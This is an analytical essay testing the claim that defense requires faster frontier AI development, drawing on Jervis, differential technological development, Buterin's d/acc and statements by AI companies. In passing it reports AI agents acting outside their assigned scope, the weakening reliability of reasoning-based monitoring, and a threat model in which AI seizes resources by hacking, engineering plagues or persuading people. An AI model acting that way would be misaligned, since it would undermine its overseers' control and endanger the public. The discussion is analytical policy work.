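# Defensive arguments for faster frontier AI development and how to test them

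## Defensive technology, dual-use AI and the origins of d/acc

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and people who speak for national security, often make the defensive argument that general AI capability must advance faster because defense requires it. They say that hackers will have powerful AI, so the people who protect computer networks need it sooner; that someone may use AI to design a pathogen, so vaccine makers need better AI too; and that a hostile state may pull ahead. General capability means skill across many tasks, such as reasoning or writing code, as opposed to skill at one protective job like filtering spam.

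The argument may be sound in some cases and unsound in others, and the word "defensive" alone is not enough to tell which. Most of the concepts that help distinguish these cases predate today's AI and come from the study of arms races and from writing on technological risk. The most recent comes from a cryptocurrency founder's blog.

### Frontier models and dual use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training on an enormous body of text and code gives it broad skills. These skills are nearly always dual-use, meaning people can use them for both protection and harm.

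Some programs copy whatever a user types into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. An AI model that finds the missing check in the code and writes an input long enough to crash the program has done work that is useful to both defenders and attackers. A defender still has to add the check, test that nothing else broke, and get the corrected version onto every machine running the old one. An attacker still has to shape the input so that the program runs the attacker's instructions, then find a machine without the correction. A better model speeds up the shared work for anyone who can use it, and whether defenders gain an advantage depends on the later steps.

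Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that whether a group can use a technology to kill or to save lives is not a reliable test of whether it is offensive or defensive. A group can kill by withholding a vaccine, but nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. He adds that many countries with nuclear arsenals have described them as defensive. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though he concedes that people often sincerely believe they are acting for someone else's good.

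### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war studied this difficulty long before people worried about AI. They call it the security dilemma: steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, and also when defensive postures differ from offensive ones.

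The offense-defense balance is the advantage of one over the other, measured by how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. If thirty cents is enough, a rival's build-up calls for a smaller response, the rival's next response is smaller still, and the arms race dies down. If it takes three dollars, the race doesn't die down in this way. Jervis separately asked whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. When striking first is better, fear alone can start a war.

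People misread the offense-defense balance, sometimes disastrously. Bismarck's wars had been short, cheap and decisive, and European statesmen before 1914 expected the next war to be similar. Instead, it became a long stalemate in the trenches.

Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell defensive means from offensive ones. If they can, a state can build defenses openly, and a neighbor that buys offensive weapons reveals its intentions. The distinction is sometimes clear, as when the United States refused to discuss limits on its fortifications in Hawaii on the ground that they posed no threat to Japan. It is harder to draw when defenses can also support an attack. Germany claimed in 1932 that French forts were offensive, and a fort can free troops who would otherwise guard a border to attack somewhere else.

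In a footnote, Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum said that if Britain built a railway and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built one and Britain did not, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. The memorandum therefore classed a railway as defensive or offensive based only on who owned it. It concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis remarks that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

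General AI capability does badly on this variable almost by definition, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's code for the bank could also find them for a thief. The balance of costs between attack and defense is an empirical matter, and it may differ between software and pathogens. The analogy is also limited because Jervis wrote about states that could attack each other, whereas a hospital attacked by extortionists will not retaliate. His comparison of costs still applies to such cases, but his conclusions about war and peace may not.

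### Why relative speed matters

The balance between attack and defense can shift either way as technology advances, which suggests trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford developed the idea further in 2022. It means advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, by speeding up the protective ones, slowing down the dangerous ones, or both.

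A technology is differential in favor of defense only if it lowers the cost of defense relative to the cost of attack. Suppose breaking into a hospital's records costs a criminal $10,000 and preventing the break-in costs the hospital $20,000. A tool that halves both costs, to $5,000 and $10,000, is not differential, because defense still costs twice as much as attack. A tool that halves only the hospital's cost moves the balance toward defense, because each side then pays $10,000.

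The first tool may still be worth having. A hospital with $12,000 to spend can now afford protection that it couldn't before. But criminals with $5,000 can now afford attacks too, so whether the hospital is better off depends on how many of them there are and whether it buys the protection. Anyone who defends the tool on these grounds has to supply evidence about budgets and behavior. Showing that the tool helps defenders is not enough, because a technology that helps both sides equally also does that, and it does not qualify as differential.

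### Buterin's program

The term d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets, and Buterin responded in late November with the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress in general.

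Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and he points to a century in which gains in life expectancy far outweighed the losses from two world wars. He differs in not expecting the pursuit of profit alone to steer technology in good directions. On his account, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers and funders to work on them.

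The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. These are connected by the political claim that good defenses make it easier to decentralize power and reduce the need for coercion. Buterin suggests that Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it easy to defend. Similarly, a more secure internet reduces the need to chase individual hackers across borders, and faster vaccines reduce the need to police the sick. For readers who already know differential technological development, he describes d/acc as a re-branding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

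He sorts defensive technology into four fields. Two concern the world of atoms. Physical defense includes missile shields, but he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, because he expects supply failures to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defense covers air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests and vaccines. The other two concern the world of bits, and he divides them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense deals with cases where they usually can, and includes the security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens without revealing who they are. For informational defense, where agreement is often harder, he looks to tools like Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that publishes a correction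 when users from across the political spectrum approve it. He admits that some of these tools fit the label of defense only loosely, since several help people reach agreement and do not protect anyone from an enemy.

A second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), settled the definition of d/acc as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. This means building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. The second condition excludes a fair number of technologies that would otherwise count as defensive.

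By then the idea had spread. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, thought the first essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of AI catastrophe had ever shared with approval. He also raised with Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it had not taken a side. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for founders called "def/acc", with an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin also noticed people who called themselves d/acc but described their focus as "OFFENSE".

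Nielsen admires d/acc but doubts that it has solved the problem of funding. Safety and security are largely public goods, which markets undersupply, and he notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Unless protective work becomes more profitable relative to other work, investment will go to whatever was already profitable. He has a deeper worry about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could wreck a civilization and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He argues that if any exist, better defenses are a good start but don't solve the main problem, which is how to avoid discovering the recipe.

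### The exception for superintelligent AI

Buterin is optimistic about most new technologies, with one large exception for AI. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that most new technologies belong with the printing press and the airplane, which people feared but whose feared harms, on balance, did not come true. He thinks superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human mental ability, may belong to a much smaller class of changes that includes humans surpassing monkeys.

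He fears three outcomes from AI. The gravest is extinction. An AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans occupy those resources and threaten the AI. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He put the chance of a terrible outcome at around 10 percent, and later told 80,000 Hours that his estimate had fallen to 8 or 9 percent. He calls the extinction scenario a speculative hypothesis and urges wariness of stories with so many steps, though he thinks this one has survived over a decade of scrutiny. The second outcome is that people who survived might live as the machines' pets, comfortable but without a say. The third is tyranny. Rulers of large empires have always had limited attention, which left distant places some freedom, and automated surveillance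 could remove that limit permanently.

He does not oppose AI as such. In the interview he distinguished "abstract capabilities improvements" from work on tools that people and machines use together, such as drawing programs where an artist corrects the result twenty times, and he would gladly speed up the tools. This distinction is awkward for anyone who borrows his vocabulary to support the defensive argument, which is an argument for advancing general capabilities.

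Buterin made the exception more specific in 2025. Critics from the AI safety community had objected that his defenses might take half a century to build, while human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and someone would have to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In reply, he favored legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He regards both as temporary measures that would give d/acc technologies time to mature. An AI that tried to take over would probably have to hack computers, release a plague or persuade people, and cyber, biological and informational defense each protect against one of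 these methods.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes the premise. It treats the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent and expects AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. If that is right, there is little case for treating AI as an exception to d/acc's ordinary rule. That rule concerns relative speed, so a promise of faster AI progress would not satisfy it without evidence that defenders gain more than attackers. On either view, we still need a practical way to test claims that faster AI development is defensive.

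## Set out the argument premise by premise

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives one of the plainest recent statements of the defensive argument, though he accepts it only in part. In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, he calls the need to build defenses against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

He starts with computer security, where he thinks models are becoming better than people at breaking into systems. He expects AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. He also worries about agents trained to do harm, agents that pursue their own objectives, and pathogens engineered with AI's help. His answer is "powerful, aligned AI for defense", where "aligned" means roughly that the AI tries to do the right thing by human standards.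 Such AI would secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

Although this argument may seem to favor speed, he warns that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he declines to endorse greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", where scaling means training models with increasing computing power. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a set of safety standards.

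Pachocki thinks that this is the best argument for speed and that it does not justify maximum speed for long. Listing the argument's assumptions helps explain how both can be true.

### The five premises

Pachocki does not lay the argument out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. The threat will come whatever this developer does.
2. Existing models cannot meet it, even if defenders use them fully.
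3. A more capable general model can.
4. Going faster gets that model to defenders sufficiently ahead of attackers.
5. The gain in protection exceeds the risk that going faster adds.

Together, the five premises imply that the developer should train the stronger model sooner. If any of them is false, this argument fails, though another argument for speed might still succeed.

People easily overrate an argument with this structure, because each step can be likely even when the whole is not. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the four together about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A 41 percent chance of preventing a disaster is worth a lot and may be enough, depending on the risk that comes with it, which is the subject of premise 5. But evidence about the threat, however alarming, supports only premise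 1.

Premise 1 looks strong for any single company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicts that similar capabilities will soon spread, potentially to people with no commitment to using them safely. Falling prices also make capabilities available to more people. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the White House science office that the cost of using AI at a given level of capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 worth of AI today will need $100 worth in two years, and one company's restraint will not prevent that.

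The premise is weaker for the leading developers taken together. Each can truthfully say that the others will go ahead anyway, but what the others build is part of the threat. Followers' progress may also depend on the leaders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a better one. If that is right, each new American model also helps Chinese developers build their next one sooner. Relevant evidence includes the follower lag, the time by which other developers trail the frontier, and especially whether followers speed up when the leader does.

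Premise 2 needs its clause about full use, because a hospital that has never run an AI model on its own software has not shown that existing models are inadequate. The best support for the premise is that some flaws escaped every earlier method. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Stopping hostile agents in real time may also require better models than today's. But if defenders mostly lack staff, money or a safe time to take systems offline, a better model would find more flaws without reducing the number left unrepaired. The premise therefore depends on evidence about remediation, which means fixing a discovered flaw and installing the fix where it is needed.

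Premise 3 has direct evidence, at least in software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to the model's strength in coding and reasoning, and reports that the Firefox team, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This does not show that the model had to be a general one. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research specifically but has other priorities, so AI developers evidently have some choice about which skills to advance. A system built mainly to check repairs or watch a network might help defenders nearly as much as a general model while helping attackers less.

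Pachocki also wants the defensive AI to be aligned, and he says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's trained behavior will carry over to new situations. The more capable model in premise 3 therefore has to be one that defenders can trust with access to their systems. Whether the premise holds may differ between cyberdefense and biodefense, since software patches can be tested on a computer but vaccines have to be tested in people.

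Premise 4 is about the head start, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of an equivalent one. The premise is most plausible for a developer that keeps its model secure, gives it to defenders first and has no close rivals. Each month such a developer saves in training can give defenders another month for repairs. If rivals follow closely, or if somebody steals the model, attackers get an equivalent capability sooner too. The premise includes the word "sufficiently" because a head start of three months does little about a flaw that takes a year to fix.

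Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own estimate, in the Glasswing announcement, that defending the world's infrastructure might take years while frontier capabilities are likely to advance substantially within months. Anthropic sensibly concludes that defenders need to act now. But if repairs take longer than new capabilities do, there is little reason to make new capabilities arrive sooner.

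The case for premise 5 is partly that somebody will build the stronger model anyway, so a careful developer adds little risk by building it first. Pachocki gives some further support when he says that progress on safety has been closely tied to general progress. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, which became possible only when models learned to reason that way. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. He also says that OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned scope in the recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A count of repaired flaws leaves out problems like these. One can judge how seriously developers take them by looking at their spending and at what they do when safety conflicts with the schedule.

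Pachocki seems confident about premises 1 and 3, but he doubts that premise 5 will stay true at maximum speed. His version of the argument also limits how fast developers should go. If defense requires aligned AI, a developer that moves faster than it can align its models will produce models unfit for defense.

### Three different requests

People who talk about AI for defense may want defenders to use existing models, defenders to get new models before everyone else, or developers to train stronger models sooner. Their statements often don't distinguish between these three proposals, which need quite different evidence.

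Pachocki's essay shows how easily this happens. He writes that "we are currently in a narrow window to use the best available models" to tighten the security of critical systems. Those models already exist, so anyone persuaded by this sentence can act on it without training anything, and it does not by itself support training stronger models sooner. His case for much smarter models rests on other claims, that the risks will grow and that defenders will need protective measures nobody has invented yet. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog the next day. He kept the sentence about the strongest argument and the warning about recklessness but left out the sentence about the window. Someone who read only the excerpt would see the argument for training but not the call to use existing models.

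The argument for defenders using existing models requires only that the threat is real and that the models help. A second proposal, usually called differential access, is to give vetted defenders a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. It also requires that the developer can tell defenders from attackers and keep the model from leaking. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its differential access program, which has three tiers for qualifying security professionals. Neither proposal requires faster training, and a developer can lengthen defenders' head start by releasing a model to the public later. Only the argument for training stronger models sooner needs all five premises.

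Suppose a developer expects to finish a new model in June, and a water utility wants to protect its software. The utility can start scanning its software now with last year's model. If the developer gives the utility the new model in June and holds back the public release until December, the utility gets a six-month head start, provided no attacker gets an equivalent model elsewhere. The developer could instead hurry and finish in March. If the public release then moves forward to September, the head start is still six months, and both the utility and the attackers get the model three months earlier.

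To tell which request a statement makes, we can ask how much of what it calls for people could still do if every developer stopped training new frontier models for a year. Whatever they could still do does not depend on faster training. Faster training may still be needed, because today's models could be good enough against this year's attackers but too weak against those of 2028. That prediction needs its own evidence.

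### What the open letter asks for

The most widely backed recent statement on AI and defense is *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of August 27, 2026, that OpenAI published with more than 100 technology companies and others. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security firm CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described the letter as a warning that organizations have only months to prepare.

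Although many AI companies back the letter, it doesn't ask for faster AI development. It asks every organization to make cyberdefense an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses. It asks security companies to help critical services install defensive tools and check that repairs work. It asks governments to share intelligence about threats, pay for the defense of essential services that can't afford it, and speed up the expansion of programs that give trusted defenders access to AI. It asks the developers of frontier models to provide access, money and hands-on help. The word "training" appears only in the list of things these developers should offer to defenders with few resources, where it means teaching people.

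Each of these is a request to use existing models, widen access or do ordinary security work. People could carry out all of them in a year with no new frontier models. With only months to prepare, they would have to do most of the work with models that exist or are nearly finished anyway.

The letter also fits poorly with premise 2. It recommends "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and frontier capabilities for the hardest problems. The weaknesses it lists include old bugs, excessive permissions, weak authentication, unpatched software and under-resourced security teams. AI can help with several of these, but a hospital with enough staff and money could fix many of them using tools it already has. The signatories propose to measure progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, none of which is a model's test score.

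The Irish Times described the letter as asking AI labs to provide their best models to organizations like hospitals. The letter's own language is a little weaker, with phrases such as "responsible model access" and "capable defensive AI", but either way the request is for access. The letter comes closest to welcoming faster progress where it says that cyber capabilities are advancing worldwide and that this "can be a net positive", because no single company should control the future. But that describes progress already happening, and the letter does not call for speeding it up.

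Because the signatories are silent on faster training, nobody can cite the letter as evidence that 100 companies believe defense requires it. The signatories don't necessarily oppose faster training, since several of them build frontier models as a business.

### From cyber capabilities to a "decisive lead"

Most of the Glasswing announcement is also about using and sharing a model that Anthropic had already trained. Near the end, Anthropic mentions its discussions with US officials and says that securing critical infrastructure is a top national security priority for democratic countries. It then calls the new cyber capabilities "another reason" for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

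The capabilities show that an adversary with such a model could do serious harm, but a lead prevents that harm only if someone makes good use of the time it provides. Defenders could repair their systems, or a government could build its own means of attack and rely on the threat of retaliation. The announcement leaves open which of these the lead is for, and only repairs protect a hospital regardless of who attacks it. A lead over China also does nothing to stop a criminal gang that gets an equivalent model from another source, and Anthropic expects such capabilities to spread soon.

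A leader can also keep its lead by holding its competitor back instead of going faster itself. Anthropic mostly recommends this approach in its paper on 2028. It estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and it thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on advanced chips and disrupting distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise named access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, as the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

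The paper does ask democracies to adopt AI faster, which is closer to the request to use existing models. It also assumes that American developers will keep advancing quickly, and that an advantage in computing power will compound as AI systems help build their successors. But someone could accept all its policy proposals and still think that American developers should train new models more slowly.

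Anthropic's best argument for the lead is that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find software flaws and chain them together on its own. The party could then have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is a serious reason to care who is first. It also resembles the British reasoning about the Seistan railway, in which everything depended on who built the line. Anthropic is less open to Jervis's complaint about that reasoning, because it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety.

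Anthropic also says that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, a comfortable lead is valuable partly because it lets the leader be careful. This supports premise 5 only if the leader actually uses some of its lead to do so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also reasoned from cybersecurity to geopolitics in a June 2026 essay. He wrote that Mythos Preview matters more broadly because it proves that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

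### Earlier versions of the argument

Anthropic's phrase "another reason" implies that the company already had reasons for wanting a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both argued for being at or ahead of the frontier well before any model could do what Mythos Preview did, and cyberdefense was not their main reason.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives safety research as the reason to work at the frontier. Some of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them will provide convincing evidence of it.

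In the document, Anthropic argues for staying near the frontier but says it might prefer slower progress. It says it must make every effort to avoid safety research that hastens the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally does not publish capabilities research, it says, because it does not want to speed up progress. It also reports that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before deploying it publicly. Its stated goal is to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is close to Bostrom's idea. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the document, found it unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He expected the company's founders, funders and employees all to face enormous incentives to accelerate, and he thought a promise to resist them needed an extended defense.

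By October 2024, speed had become part of the plan. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Scaling quickly means building stronger models sooner. Amodei's purpose was partly defensive, since he feared that authoritarian states might overpower democracies. But he also wanted the coalition to achieve "robust military superiority" and to offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it.

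Amodei wrote that AI can in principle help both good and bad actors, and that he saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy and peace. He did not claim that AI favors defense, so his argument depends almost entirely on who has the advantage. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

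OpenAI's submission on the US AI Action Plan, which Lehane signed in March 2025, argues mainly from competition with China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had recently released a strong reasoning model, and Lehane takes this as a sign that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Among other policies, he therefore wants the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws, including state rules on the security of frontier models. He wants courts and legislators to treat training on copyrighted material as fair use, which he calls a matter of national security. He also wants government to help finance data centers and speed up permits for power lines. More data centers and more data would probably make training faster, but Lehane does not try to show that faster training would make a hospital or a power grid safer.

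Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed in GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump's AI policy* that maintaining US leadership in AI is a national security imperative. He also agreed with much of what OpenAI proposed, but he worried about the interests of some of Washington's most influential advocates on AI policy.

The submission also contains a good argument for using existing models. Lehane wrote that federal employees, especially those in national security, were largely unable to use AI. He blamed this partly on the government's security approval for cloud services, which took 12 to 18 months, compared with a commercial standard of one to three. OpenAI proposed temporary waivers that could give agencies access to new services about 12 months earlier. An agency that gets a finished model a year sooner gains as much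 time as it would if the developer had trained the model a year sooner. Faster approval also gives attackers no new capability, provided the lighter checks don't let insecure software into government networks.

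## Compare the claim with what d/acc asks for

A company that wants to train stronger models sooner could make its plan sound more principled by calling it d/acc. Few companies do this, so it is worth checking who uses the label before asking whether it would fit.

### Who says "defensive acceleration"

Investors use the phrase most openly. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Matt Clifford (2024) announced the startup program at Entrepreneurs First that Buterin's essay helped inspire. He had recently advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute. He defines def/acc as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats, including pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He recommends and quotes Buterin's essay, but his definition leaves out decentralization. He thinks people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it ("blunt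 the spear") or by building better defenses ("strengthen the shield"), which he calls "close to a free lunch".

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, agreed to help with the program. Clifford was looking for founders with ideas for things like pandemic detection, and his investments were too small to pay for a frontier model, so Clark's involvement doesn't make Anthropic's case for its own models a d/acc argument.

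Cryptocurrency funders use the d/acc label differently, and count concentrated power itself as one of the threats. Gitcoin, which funds public goods, applies the label to community energy, mutual aid, and open-source replacements for network monopolies.

Among frontier developers, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest. In January 2026 he announced that OpenAI's coding products would soon reach the "High" cybersecurity risk level in the company's own framework. HackerNoob Tips' *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* quotes him as naming "defensive acceleration" as the main remedy and explaining it as helping people patch bugs. Tech Trends reports the same phrase. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, he planned to start by restricting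 misuse and shift toward defense over time. He also thought it essential to deploy current models quickly, because stronger ones were coming. Altman was talking about patching software with models that OpenAI had built or was about to release. He may have taken the phrase from Buterin or come up with it himself.

OpenAI uses related language in its cybersecurity action plan, which recommends "controlled acceleration", meaning getting advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) promises to help "democratize" software patching. Here the word means giving many people a company's product. Buterin uses "democratic" to describe preventing power from concentrating in a few hands, and a company can spread its product widely while becoming more powerful itself.

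Pachocki makes the most explicit case for training much smarter models without using either label, so it would be unfair to accuse frontier developers of using Buterin's vocabulary to justify a race. But someone could still use it that way, and an official who hears "defensive acceleration" may assume that it includes faster training.

### What is left when one element is missing

In *d/acc*, Buterin explains his program partly by removing one element at a time.

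Without defense, d/acc becomes decentralized acceleration, which is roughly e/acc for people who distrust large institutions. Buterin thinks much of the enthusiasm for "decentralized AI" fits this description. This approach may stop one faction from ruling the world. But where attack is easier than defense, people face a constant risk that catastrophe will strike, or that someone will offer to protect them and then stay in power permanently.

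Without decentralization, d/acc becomes safety under central control. In the extreme version, everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. A milder version is the resistance to public scrutiny that Buterin sees in biotechnology. He objects that the center is often a source of risk. His examples are government-funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic, though this origin is disputed, and the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

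People who drop acceleration try to make themselves safer by slowing technology in general. Buterin objects that delay does harm and that whoever cheats most will get ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't expect this kind of restraint to work forever.

How closely the developers' argument matches d/acc depends on the version. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders looks like defense without decentralization, provided that defenders gain more from it than attackers. A plan to advance general capability as fast as possible and keep it in a few hands is further from d/acc. It isn't decentralized, and unless someone shows that defenders gain more, it isn't differential either. Buterin doesn't discuss acceleration that is neither decentralized nor differential, but he would presumably like it less than any of the alternatives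 he does discuss.

His remark about cheating could help an advocate of speed, since it resembles the premise that the threat will come whatever one developer does. But he makes the remark when arguing against slowing technology in general, and he treats superintelligent AI as an exception.

### Who has to be in charge

Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He wants tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. One way to check a tool against this standard is to imagine it in the hands of whoever we trust least. A terrorist with an air filter can only clean the air, but one with a model that can break into a power grid's computers could attack the grid. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of this sort of risk.

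Neither Pachocki's proposal nor Amodei's is the kind of protection Buterin describes, though either may turn out well. Pachocki's relies on good AIs, since he wants powerful, aligned AI to protect people from other AI. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies relies on good governments.

Frontier developers can reasonably reply that what people make with a model matters more than the model itself. If a model finds a flaw in a browser and engineers repair it, the repair protects users regardless of who runs the AI company. Buterin accepts a similar argument, listing present-day and near-future AI among his reasons for optimism because people can use it to build other technologies. He also mentions progress in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended. A patch can therefore meet his requirement even if the model that found the flaw does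 not. But to justify a stronger model this way, a developer would have to show that its uses will protect people more than they harm them, including uses by people who copy or steal it.

Buterin also discusses a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race for a decisive lead and then, in Buterin's summary, essentially force China to sign a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race between several powers with the flaws of centralization. If somebody has to be limited, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of cooperating. He says that imposing export controls inherently means trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. His objection therefore also applies to Anthropic's proposals for staying ahead of China, which rely heavily on export controls.

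This doesn't show that the proposals are bad policy. Someone who thinks the Chinese Communist Party is much more dangerous than the American government has a reason to reject an equal footing. But that person disagrees with Buterin on a central part of d/acc and shouldn't use that label for the plan.

### The hardware pause

Buterin's emergency plan makes it even harder to cite him in support of racing, because it would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer laptops. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

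All three would have to sign, and one set of signatures would work for every device, so the signers could not shut down one country's data centers while keeping another's running. That makes it hard to exempt an army or a favored company. Buterin says the ability to shut data centers down would do developers little harm until somebody used it.

Suppose a training run takes three months with today's computing power, and a developer keeps the same share of whatever computing power remains after a cut. The same run would take about 30 months after a 90 percent cut and 300 months, or 25 years, after a 99 percent cut, so in either case the developer could not finish it within a two-year pause. Buterin thinks a year of urgent preparation could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But he regards the pause as temporary because he thinks that in about five years, a laptop will probably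 be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

The plan has drawbacks by Buterin's own standards. Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing, which gives three institutions a lot of power. A pause would also take computing power from defenders who use AI to watch their networks. Buterin evidently thinks these drawbacks might be acceptable, so his position is an odd one to cite in favor of racing.

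His statements in 2026 are consistent with this. On February 9 he posted on X about how Ethereum and AI might fit together. Coinspeaker describes his view as being that people racing to build more powerful systems may overlook the need for distributed control. The Crypto Reports' *Vitalik Buterin's Blueprint* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ethereum, to him, is about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". ForkLog reports a similar statement, that the main task of this era is not to "accelerate the exponent even further" but to choose where it goes. General AI capability is among the least differentiated technologies.

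People can therefore fairly use d/acc's terms to argue for helping defenders use existing models or for building protective tools with AI, but not for a race to train stronger general models. Such a race fails Buterin's test, though it might still be justified on other grounds.

### Problems with d/acc itself

Supporters of d/acc have no agreed measure of "defensive". Clifford treats missile defense as an obvious example and says that with better missile defenses, a recent book about nuclear war would end happily after a few pages. But a missile shield, like the French forts Germany complained about, can also support an attack, because its owner has less to fear from retaliation. Gitcoin's examples include mutual aid networks, which are hard to compare with a missile shield on any scale.

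Nobody polices the d/acc label either. In many countries, a farmer who falsely sells food as organic can be fined, but someone who calls an attack tool d/acc risks little more than criticism from Buterin. A certifier might help, but a movement that distrusts central authority would have trouble agreeing on one. Buterin also admits that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He thinks this damages public trust and encourages people to worry about whether their team is winning.

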